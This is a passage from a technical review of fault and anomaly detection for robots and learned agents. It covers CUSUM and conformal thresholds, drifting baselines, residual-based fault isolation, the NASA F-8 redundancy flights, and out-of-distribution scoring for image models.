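The result holds when the readings are independent and the engineers know their distribution both before and after the fault. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation is optimal only for faults of that size. The best rule also depends on how performance is measured. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead of taking the maximum, as CUSUM does. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*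 (2009), it is best on average for a fault that begins after a long period of normal operation.

### Residuals that share a reading

The cart's residuals are not independent, and the correlation between neighbours is about −0.49. Each residual uses the current position reading and the previous one, so every reading appears in two successive residuals with opposite signs. If the receiver reads 0.5 m too far forward once, one residual is 0.5 m too high and the next is 0.5 m too low.

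This happens to help the cart, because most of the noise cancels when CUSUM adds up the residuals. With h = 8, false alarms almost never happen. Engineers could lower h to 3 and still get only about one false alarm an hour. The delays would then fall from four steps to two and from sixteen to six.

Errors that persist from one step to the next make false alarms far more frequent. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of +0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what the formula for independent residuals gives. One remedy is to run CUSUM on a Kalman filter's innovations, which are independent if the model is right. Xie and colleagues describe a more general remedy, which calculates the likelihood of each reading given all the earlier ones. It is still close to optimal under suitable conditions, but engineers need to know how the readings depend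 on each other.

### Setting the threshold from recorded data

Nobody can write down the distribution of a learned world model's residuals, so engineers usually set the threshold from a recording of normal operation. Conformal prediction does this in a way that guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. Given n scores from normal operation, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, in ascending order. With 99 scores and α = 5%, that is the 95th score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands above the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. For α = 0.1%, the engineers need at least 999 scores.

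Calibrating a detector on normal data can guarantee its rate of false alarms but not its rate of true detections, because normal data contain no information about how high a fault will score. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a detector on steps from an agent's training environment and incorrectly says that this guarantees the rate of true detections.

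The argument about ranks also requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Scores from consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable. A robot's camera image resembles the previous one, and the cart's neighbouring residuals tend to have opposite signs, so shuffling the steps would destroy a visible pattern.

Short-lived dependence may do little damage. Barber and Pananjady (2025) prove in *Predictive inference for time series* that, as long as conditions stay the same, the error rate rises by at most roughly the length of the data's memory divided by the number of calibration steps. Only the cart's adjacent residuals are related, so 1,000 calibration steps limit the increase to about 0.1 percentage points. That hardly matters if the target false-alarm rate is 5%, but it could double the number of false alarms if the target is 0.1%.

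Many robotics researchers avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one data point. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) smooth the scores within each normal run, keep the highest, and set the threshold from these maxima. Then only the runs need to be exchangeable, and α limits the chance of any false alarm during a run. The drawback is that a 1% limit requires at least 99 normal runs.

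A single threshold for the whole run is also conservative because the hardest moment of the task determines it, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes. A threshold that varies over the run can be tighter at other moments. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a varying threshold, but acknowledges that exchangeability is only approximate when the robot attempts tasks that were not in the calibration data. Ward and colleagues give a similar warning about worn hardware and drifting sensors. The guarantee is therefore weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where an agent most needs it.

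### Betting against normal operation

Conformal test martingales accumulate evidence, as CUSUM does, but without a formula for the noise. At each step, the detector computes a p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the newest one. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The detector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets at each step that the next p-value will be small. Because the bets are fair, the stake doesn't grow on average during normal operation, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

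One bet in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p at each step. Even if every new score is the highest yet, the stake takes 18 steps to reach 1,000, the alarm level for α = 0.1%.

A detector that always made this bet would have the same problem as Wald's test. In normal operation, the stake typically shrinks by about 4% per step. After an hour on dry ground, the cart would need more than 400 extreme scores in a row to raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of standard versions can grow in proportion to the time before the fault. They fix this by starting a new stake at every step and combining them all, so that losses from before the fault don't offset the evidence after it. In one simulation, this method was about 350 times faster at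 detecting the faults that began latest.

When false alarms are rare, the new method's delay approaches log γ / D, the same as for a CUSUM that is given both distributions, even though the new method is given neither. This result assumes that readings are independent and that the fault begins after plenty of normal data. If a fault begins early, faulty scores soon outnumber normal ones, and the detector ends up comparing new scores mainly with faulty ones.

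### Baselines that follow slow change

Sensors age and temperatures change, so a threshold set last year may give constant false alarms today. A common answer is to subtract a moving baseline b from each residual r:

b(t) = b(t−1) + λ [r(t) − b(t−1)]

A small λ makes the baseline follow the residual slowly. If the residual drifts by d per step, the baseline eventually lags it by a constant d/λ, and the detector measures only that gap.

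Suppose the cart's wheel sensor starts to read too fast, and the error grows by 1 mm/s every second. With λ = 0.01, the gap settles at 0.1 m, or 0.14 standard deviations, well below CUSUM's allowance of 0.5. After an hour the sensor reads 3.6 m/s too fast, and CUSUM has probably raised no alarm. With a fixed baseline, it would have raised one within about eight minutes.

A smaller λ would reveal this fault, but it would also trigger alarms for harmless changes that happen at the same speed. A sensor that is failing and one that is warming up can produce identical residuals, and an attacker can exploit this by introducing false signals slowly.

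*WATCH* adapts more selectively. It reweights its calibration data when the inputs shift mildly, but raises an alarm if they move far outside the familiar range or if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, and its patients start to be younger. *WATCH* adapts without an alarm because younger patients are well represented in the training data. A new infection that is especially severe in children would trigger an alarm. But *WATCH* could treat sensor drift as a mild shift if the readings stay within the familiar range and the drift doesn't yet make the predictions worse.

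Engineers can limit the damage by keeping the original baseline and capping how far the moving baseline can get from it. With a cap of 0.5 m, the cart's detector would raise an alarm after the wheel sensor had drifted for about ten to twenty minutes. The right cap depends on how much harmless drift to expect, which engineers have to learn from the sensor's specifications or by checking the sensor against a trusted instrument.

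## Finding out which sensor failed, or whether the world changed

An alarm means that the readings no longer fit the model, but the agent still has to find out why, because different causes can produce the same residual. Suppose the wheel sensor on the cart from earlier reads 10 m/s, but the cart's reported position advances by only 8 m each second, giving a residual of −2 m. The wheel sensor may be reading 2 m/s too high, false satellite signals (spoofing) may be shifting the reported position back by 2 m each second, or the wheels may be slipping by 2 m/s on ice.

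The residual equals the false drift in position, minus the wheel sensor's error, minus the slip. That is one equation with three unknowns, and more readings of the same kind can't separate them. After an hour the agent would have a very precise estimate of the total, −2 m per second, but still couldn't tell how much each unknown contributes.

An agent can use several residuals to tell two causes apart, but only if the causes shift those residuals in different proportions. If causes can occur together, the agent needs at least as many independent residuals as causes to work out the size of each.

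The timing of an error sometimes helps identify its source too. If the wheel sensor's error appears suddenly, its reading jumps by 2 m/s without any command to the motor, and the speed relation is off by 14 times its normal noise for one second. An error that grows by 1 mm/s every second produces no such signal.

There are often more than three possible causes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, adds readings that arrive late and actions that the machine didn't carry out as commanded. It therefore treats any inference from a residual to a single root cause as conditional on accurate records of what the machine did and when. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) illustrates the harm a wrong inference can do with a hypothetical model whose errors rise after someone replaces a sensor. If recalibrating the new sensor removes the errors, the model was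 fine, and retraining would only have fitted it to the sensor's offset.

### Structured residuals

Engineers can add sensors and design residuals so that each responds to some faults and ignores others. These are called structured residuals. Suppose the cart also has a radar that measures its speed over the ground, and a sensor on another wheel. It can then compute three residuals each second:

A = change in position − first wheel speed

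B = change in position − radar speed

C = first wheel speed − second wheel speed

| Cause | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wheel sensor reads 2 m/s too high | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| False signals drag the position back 2 m each second | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| All wheels slip by 2 m/s on ice | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar reads 2 m/s too high | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Second wheel sensor reads 2 m/s too high | 0 | 0 | −2 |

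Every row has a different pattern of zeros, which the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls the fault's signature. Isolating a fault means finding the signature that matches the alarms. The cart needs both extra sensors because spoofing would look like ice without the radar, and a fault in the first wheel sensor would look like ice without the second wheel sensor.

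The match depends on every threshold working. If the first wheel sensor's error is large enough to trigger A but C narrowly misses its threshold, the agent wrongly concludes that it is on ice and trusts the faulty sensor.

Simultaneous faults are harder to tell apart. If the cart slips by 2 m/s on ice while its radar reads 2 m/s too high, the residuals are −2, −2 and 0, the same as in spoofing. Separating any combination of faults requires what *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls strong isolability. In the simplest arrangement, each fault has a residual that no other fault affects. The cart has only three residuals for five causes, so it can't achieve this.

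A bank of observers applies the same idea to filters. Each observer predicts the readings in a way that one particular fault cannot disturb. When that fault occurs, every observer raises an alarm except the one that is blind to it, as *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) explains. The cart could run three:

| Observer | What it compares | First wheel sensor fails | Spoofing | Ice |
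|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the first wheel sensor | Receiver, radar, second wheel | Silent | Alarm | Alarm |
| Blind to the receiver | Radar, both wheels | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
| Blind to ice | Receiver with radar, wheel with wheel | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |

If all three raise an alarm, none of these causes alone can explain the readings. The radar may have failed, for example, or two things may have gone wrong at once.

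Some working robots need less detail than this. *Ground-Fusion* (2024), a navigation system for wheeled robots, compares the movement measured by the wheels with the movement measured by inertial sensors. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it leaves the wheel data out of its position estimate. It treats wheel slip and a broken wheel sensor alike, which is reasonable for navigation because the wheel data is misleading either way. *Ultra-Fusion* (2026) makes a similar comparison and also checks satellite fixes against its own short-term prediction. But a robot that has to brake must distinguish ice from a broken sensor, because it takes much longer to stop on ice.

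### Testing by action

An agent can also learn more from its existing sensors by taking an action that would affect their readings differently depending on the cause. Control engineers call this active fault diagnosis, and *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) contrasts it with passive diagnosis, which uses no test signal.

Suppose the original cart, without radar or a second wheel sensor, cuts its motor and holds the brake on until it has stopped:

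| Cause | Wheel sensor reads | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor 2 m/s too high | 2 m/s | Steady |
| Spoofing | 0 m/s | Moves back 2 m each second |
| Ice | 0 m/s | Steady |

Before braking, all three causes gave identical readings. They now differ because the agent knows its true speed, zero, without relying on either sensor.

This diagnosis assumes that the cart has really stopped, that there is only one cause, and that the cause persists during the test. An attacker who sees the cart brake could stop dragging the position back, which would make spoofing look like ice. The diagnosis also assumes that the wheel sensor's error is a constant offset. A sensor that reads 25% too high shows 10 m/s when the cart moves at 8 m/s, but correctly shows zero when it stops, so this fault looks like ice too. Letting the cart coast with its motor idle could distinguish this fault from ice.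 The wheels need hardly any grip while coasting, so the slip should disappear while the 25% error remains.

The test must also be safe. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, a cart sliding at 8 m/s needs about 33 m to stop.

If slip is proportional to speed, driving faster would distinguish ice from the other two causes, but it wouldn't distinguish a wheel sensor offset from spoofing, because both would still give −2 m. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) warns against choosing the test with the largest average separation between causes, because such a test can separate one pair widely and still leave the true fault hard to distinguish from another cause.

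Some faults can be found only by an active test. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies robots with a weakened motor that the current task doesn't use. The robot's readings have exactly the same distribution as a healthy robot's, so no amount of passive data would reveal the fault. The method sends test commands to one motor at a time and measures how closely the response matches the one predicted for a weak motor. It found 75% of the faults in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, compared with 8.5% for tests chosen at random. On a simulated humanoid it found only 16.5%, and some rival methods did better. The method assumes that at most one motor has changed.

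### NASA's F-8 flights

NASA's research jet with paired sensors was an F-8 fighter converted to digital fly-by-wire, in which computers move the control surfaces. *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978) describes the physical relations between the jet's different instruments as a third "vote". *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) reports how the final software worked and performed.

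The software monitored ten pairs of instruments about 17 times a second, including gyros, accelerometers, altimeters and angle-of-attack vanes. It worked in three steps:

1. **Detect.** It averaged the difference between the two instruments over a short window. A large average meant that one of them had failed.
2. **Predict.** It calculated what each suspect should read from other kinds of instrument. For a gyro that measures pitch rate, it used the change in the aircraft's attitude. For an angle-of-attack vane, it calculated the lift and drag that the vane's reading implied and compared them with the measured acceleration.
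3. **Isolate.** It ran a modified sequential probability ratio test on each suspect.

The modification added a worst-case error term. A healthy gyro that is mounted slightly crooked leaves a lasting residual whenever the aircraft rolls, and an ordinary sequential test would eventually flag this as a failure. At every step, the F-8 software therefore subtracted the largest contribution to the evidence that could have come from known sources of error, including misalignment, scale errors, gusts and mistakes in the aerodynamic model. It declared a sensor failed only if the remaining evidence passed a threshold set for a one-in-10,000 chance of error.

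In one flight test, engineers added an error of 3° per second to one pitch rate gyro and simulated a misalignment of about 1° in the other, which was still working. As the aircraft rolled, the misaligned gyro's residual grew in the direction that would suggest a failure, but it stayed within the allowance. The software correctly identified the first gyro as the faulty one after 1.3 seconds.

Comparing the pair first also meant that the physical relations had to be accurate only for the few seconds between detection and isolation, so slow errors had little time to build up.

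The aircraft made thirteen test flights between September 1979 and July 1981. The software ran alongside the existing system and never controlled which sensors the aircraft used. Most of the faults were simulated ones that the pilot inserted through the computer. In steady flight at Mach 0.6, the average isolation times were:

| Instrument | Inserted error | Isolation time |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | 0.3 s |
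| Angle-of-attack vane | 3° | 0.5 s |
| Pitch rate gyro | 3° per second | 0.9 s |
| Normal (roughly vertical) accelerometer | 0.3 g | 6.5 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 0.3 g | 7.3 s |

The last two took longer mainly because the software checked them against changes in airspeed, which a gust can also cause. The allowance for gusts was generous, and Deckert suggests reducing it in calm air. Until the software identified the failed instrument, the design would average the two instruments' readings, which halves the error reaching the flight controls.

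Two real failures also occurred. When an angle-of-attack vane developed an electrical fault, the software identified it 24 seconds before the existing system detected any disagreement. On another occasion, one of the three flight computers failed, and every signal it read jumped to its negative maximum. A simple check for sudden jumps flagged all these signals immediately, and the physical tests confirmed every failure within 1.3 seconds.

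### Errors that both copies share

The software's one notable weakness on the last three flights was in isolating a positive error in a normal accelerometer during hard turns. The engineers traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both were wrong by 0.05 because they drew air pressure from the same openings. When the engineers removed this error from the recorded data, isolation worked well.

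A shared error like this is called a common-cause error. Comparing the two Mach meters could not reveal it, because they agreed. But the software also used their reading to check the accelerometers, multiplying the aircraft's speed by its pitch rate to calculate the acceleration in a turn. An error of Mach 0.05 is about 16 m/s. In a 3 g turn with the nose pitching at 5° per second, that makes the calculated acceleration wrong by about 0.15 g, half as large as the fault the software was trying to isolate.

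The 1978 design partly addressed common-cause errors by running the physical tests periodically, even when the two instruments agreed, to catch changes that affected both in the same way, such as heat. In the version that flew, the tests began only after a disagreement. The two frozen vanes on the Airbus near Bilbao were also a common-cause failure. Adding copies of a sensor helps only if they can fail independently, so a sensor that works on a different principle is often more useful than another of the same kind.

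### What mattered most on the F-8

Deckert concluded that using an optimal decision rule on the F-8 mattered much less than correctly interpreting slow errors in the residuals. A lasting residual could come from a failed sensor, a crooked mounting or an inaccurate lift calculation, and no decision rule can distinguish these causes unless engineers design it to.

The engineers learned about many of these errors only from flight data. The altimeters, for example, lagged behind the true altitude and stuck by 10 to 30 m, which made the altitude test nearly useless for isolating faulty accelerometers. When the engineers deliberately made the lift calculation 10% wrong, the software sometimes could not identify the failed vane, but it never flagged the healthy one. Allowing for worst-case errors therefore tends to make the software identify the failed sensor late or not at all, instead of identifying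 the wrong one.

Deckert describes the analysis behind these allowances as painstaking and tedious, and considers it impractical to repeat for every aircraft in a fleet. The tests also covered only about nine hours of flight, which is far too little to measure a false alarm rate. A system that averages one false alarm every ten hours has a 41% chance of raising none in nine.

### Learned agents

Learned agents face the same ambiguity, usually without equations for the machine. A rise in a world model's prediction error isn't enough to tell whether the sensors or the world changed. In one test in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the controller's surprise rose when the sensor readings drifted, even though the physical dynamics stayed fixed. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025)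 notes that most work on changing environments concerns dynamics and rewards, and that changes in how the agent observes the world remain underexplored.

For robot arms guided by cameras, the time when a problem first appears is a useful clue to its cause. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, point out that a moved camera changes the first image, whereas a stiffer controller or a heavier load changes nothing until the arm moves. They therefore run a 30-step test before each task, pushing the arm along one axis at a time, two steps forward and two back. A change in the strength of the response scales the movement, a delay shifts it in time, and a constant outside force leaves the arm displaced at the end.

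In simulation, correcting the commands with these estimates raised one policy's success rate under unfamiliar changes from 61.0% to 89.7%. But the method relies on the arm's own measurements of its movement, so if those were 20% too low, the arm would appear to have become weaker. The method also assumes that the changes stay constant during the task and that pushing along one axis doesn't move the arm along another.

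*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model to test explanations for the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what was observed. For each possible distortion of the arm's commands, such as a rotation or a change of scale, the method calculates what the model would have predicted if the arm had carried out the distorted command. It then finds the distortion whose prediction best matches what the camera recorded. This uses only the part of the residual that a distortion could produce, because the total also contains the model's own errors. The total can even fall after a fault, because a weakened motor moves the arm less and the model may predict small movements more accurately.

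The method identified the main distortion in 59 of 64 simulated cases. On a real arm whose base joint was 10° out of position, the joint's own sensor showed no error, but the method used the wrist camera to estimate the offset at 10.1°. But all of these tests changed how the arm responded to commands, so they don't show whether the method would mistake a displaced camera for a faulty arm.

An agent should also be able to reject every explanation on its list. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a method that looks for changes in physical parameters such as mass, length and gravity. It identified the right parameter in all seven faults that altered only one. It also correctly rejected every parameter in seven other faults that none could explain, including swapped sensor readings and an extra constant torque. This avoids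 attributing a sensor fault to a change in gravity, but it doesn't separate sensor faults from changes in dynamics, since the extra torque is a change in dynamics and gives the same result. With measurement noise, the number of correctly identified parameters fell to as few as two of seven.

Language models can diagnose faults from the same kind of evidence, but they need a description of what each fault would look like. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gave four current models measurements of simulated robots with faulty navigation software, along with a list of possible causes. The measurements ruled out every cause except the true one and any that no test could distinguish from it, but the models named the true cause in only 27 to 38 of 94 cases. When they also received a table of what the simulator would show under each cause, they were right in 89 to 94 cases. Having the models predict the table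 themselves gave no detectable improvement.

In one example, a robot was missing a limit that should have slowed it in turns. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the robot on a long straight and wrongly ruled out this fault because the robot kept to its rated speed. Another part of the software also limited the speed, so the robot would have kept to its rated speed with or without the fault.

How certain a diagnosis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares acting on the robot's own diagnosis with asking a person first, after the robot has failed at a task. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected loss is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask whenever p is below about 59%. By this rule, even the best of Dan's four models should ask when it has only the measurements, because it was then right about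 40% of the time. With the table of signatures, all four should act.

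## Judging whether an observation looks unfamiliar

Parity relations work because engineers can write equations for positions and speeds, but a camera image contains millions of numbers, and usually no equation predicts them. Machine-learning researchers therefore often score each observation by itself, according to how much it differs from the model's training data.

Most of this research uses image classifiers. Researchers treat one set of images as normal and another as OOD, then measure how well a score separates the two. Near-OOD images, such as photos of an animal species missing from the training data, resemble the normal ones. Far-OOD images, such as close-ups of fabric, look very different.

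### Classifier confidence

A classifier computes a number a for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(aₖ) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)]

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the largest of these probabilities. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs. For a blurred cat, it computes 0.5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which gives a confidence of 62%. An airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, so the classifier computes 4 and 0, which gives a confidence of 98%. Judged by confidence, the cat therefore looks less familiar than the airplane. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier cannot give both classes a low probability when the image shows neither animal.

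*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) reports the same problem in 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When thresholds on confidence and similar scores were set to accept 95% of normal images, they also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

### Distance in feature space

Just before its final step, a classifier represents each image x as a list of features, φ(x). In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance from these features to the nearest class:

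d(x) = min over c of [φ(x) − μ_c]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [φ(x) − μ_c]

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. The formula is the same as in the chi-squared test, with features in place of residuals. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 in one feature adds 1 to the distance when that feature's standard deviation is 3, and 36 when it is 0.5.

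The score assumes that every class has normally distributed features with the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that many networks violate this assumption because the overall size of the feature values varies too much. Images with small feature values then tend to get small distances, whatever they show. A black or single-coloured image often produces small feature values, so its score may look normal. This is a serious flaw for an agent, because a dead camera may deliver such an image. On three networks, the score failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images.

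Scaling every feature vector to length 1 eliminated all these failures. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, it also reduced the average share of OOD images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, again with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses ranges instead of distances. It records the range of each feature within clusters of similar training images, then counts how many features of a new image fall outside. These are its AUROCs on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with ImageNet as the normal data. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer:

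| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (2016) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training images (2022) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Feature ranges (2026) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Near-OOD images remain much harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector that compares images with text descriptions, which scores 0.84 on one near-OOD set and 0.97 on textures.

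With ResNet-50, the original Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance at detecting near-OOD images, but with ViT-B/16 it is competitive with other methods, so a good result on one network is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another. Higher classification accuracy does not guarantee better OOD detection either, although *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes a common belief that the two go together. In an example from Müller and Hein, a classifier with 87.1% accuracy missed 58% of near-OOD images, while one with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31%.

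### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images like its training data, and many such models can also estimate the probability density p(x) of a given image. A low density should indicate an unfamiliar image, but in 2018 researchers found that these models often give unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.091 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers. This means that if one photograph is picked at random from each set, the model gives the house number the higher density 91% of the time.

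One explanation is that the most probable image can look very different from a typical one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model draws each number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density would be all zeros, a uniform grey. Its density would be about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of an ordinary sample, but the model would practically never generate even a nearly grey image, because there are vastly more noisy ones. A smooth image can therefore have a high likelihood and still be unfamiliar.

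Typicality tests check whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual value, so they can reject images that are too likely. A 2019 version raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.87. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different objects, its AUROC was only 0.55.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an observation into a shorter code and then reconstructs the observation from that code. The unfamiliarity score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Engineers train the autoencoder on normal data and hope that it will reconstruct anything else badly.

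An autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar observations well, which makes them look familiar. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses a cart's change in position per second and its wheel speed into one number, and in training the two were always equal, at between 8 and 12 m/s. It learns to reconstruct any pair of equal numbers. If the wheels slip and the pair is (8, 10), it returns (9, 9), an error of 2. But it reconstructs (50, 50) perfectly, although the cart never went faster than 12 m/s in training. Autoencoders for images can likewise learn general rules about edges and smooth surfaces that work for unfamiliar objects. Compressing the images into fewer numbers limits this, but with too few, the autoencoder reconstructs normal images badly as well.

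A 2023 method that reconstructs images with a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.39 on the house numbers, again worse than guessing.

### Features from a large pretrained model

Barkley and colleagues had much better results with features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. They left the model unchanged and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the normal images, so they didn't need class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROCs compare as follows:

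| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a diffusion model | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Typicality test (2019) | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion reconstruction (2023) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Distance in DINOv3 features (2026) | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On a harder near-OOD test with 200 ImageNet classes, average AUROC rose from 0.71 with the smallest of three DINOv3 models to 0.89 with the largest. A more elaborate detector using the same features reached 0.88, so feature quality mattered more than the detection formula.

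### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the underlying problem. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the image came from a different source. In one test, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from these three classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

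Likelihood has a similar limitation. The evidence that x is abnormal depends on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator, so choosing the best score requires some knowledge of the abnormal data. Suppose normal readings have a mean of 0, abnormal ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal readings has an AUROC of 0.86, because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, scores higher readings as more abnormal and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the abnormal readings have a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC falls to 0.08.

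Two common remedies also fall short. One is to measure how much an ensemble of networks disagrees about the label, but this disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. The other is to train a classifier to be unsure about examples of out-of-distribution images. This helps with similar images, but in one experiment it cut accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%.

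Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that mistakes in the benchmark cause some apparent failures. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a test in which office memos were the OOD class, but memos were also in its training data. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But this correction didn't close the gap Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier given labelled OOD examples reached 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it.

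The DINOv3 results offer a more practical answer, since features from a broadly trained model distinguish many things that a small classifier does not. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but they found that even with the largest DINOv2 model, a classifier trained on both normal and OOD features had more than 5% error on a hard test. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because their classifier was linear and a nonlinear one might do better.

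The objection matters less for an agent when engineers can list the likely faults. Black frames, blur and dead pixels are easier to predict than all the objects a camera might encounter, so engineers can test an unfamiliarity score on them in advance. A camera knocked slightly out of position may be harder to detect this way. Vision networks are often designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image, so their features may hardly change when the camera shifts.

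### Faults that leave every frame normal

Even perfect features cannot reveal a fault if each observation could have occurred in normal operation:

- **Frozen camera.** Nearly all normal frames score below the alarm threshold. If the camera freezes on one of them, every later score is the same and the alarm never comes.
- **Delayed feed.** Every image is genuine but arrives half a second late. At 10 m/s, the cart is already 5 m beyond the place in the picture.
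- **Plausible false position.** A spoofed position of 105 m is as familiar as the true position of 100 m. Adding the wheel speed to the observation doesn't help, because 105 m and 10 m/s is also an ordinary combination.

Comparing consecutive frames can reveal a frozen camera, because noise normally makes successive images differ slightly. To detect the other two faults, the agent has to check whether its actions change its observations as expected.

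When an unfamiliarity score triggers an alarm, it rarely shows the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several scores separated normal images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, but their values for different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

An agent can often handle an unfamiliar observation, so stopping for every one would interrupt tasks it could have completed. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, using simulated robots that closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots succeeded 41% of the time. Three monitors that measured distance from familiar images raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones, so the alarms did not distinguish success from failure. In a second task, pushing a T-shaped block, unfamiliar images tended to precede failure,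 and a distance monitor worked well.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested how changes to the image alone affect OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The simulator's state, dynamics and definition of success stayed the same. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with unaltered images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. With altered colours it succeeded in all 100 runs. It is surprising that altered colours led to fewer failures than unaltered images, so this result needs repeating before it can serve as a clear example of harmless novelty.

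The 43 failures also show that a familiar image doesn't guarantee success. A monitor that detects only novelty would have no basis for flagging them.

### Monitors that also check the policy

Sentinel, a monitor developed by Agia and colleagues, checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. The robot's policy samples a plan for the next h actions, carries out the first k, and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap for h − k steps. Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the old and new distributions differ over the overlap. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The total soon becomes high if the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

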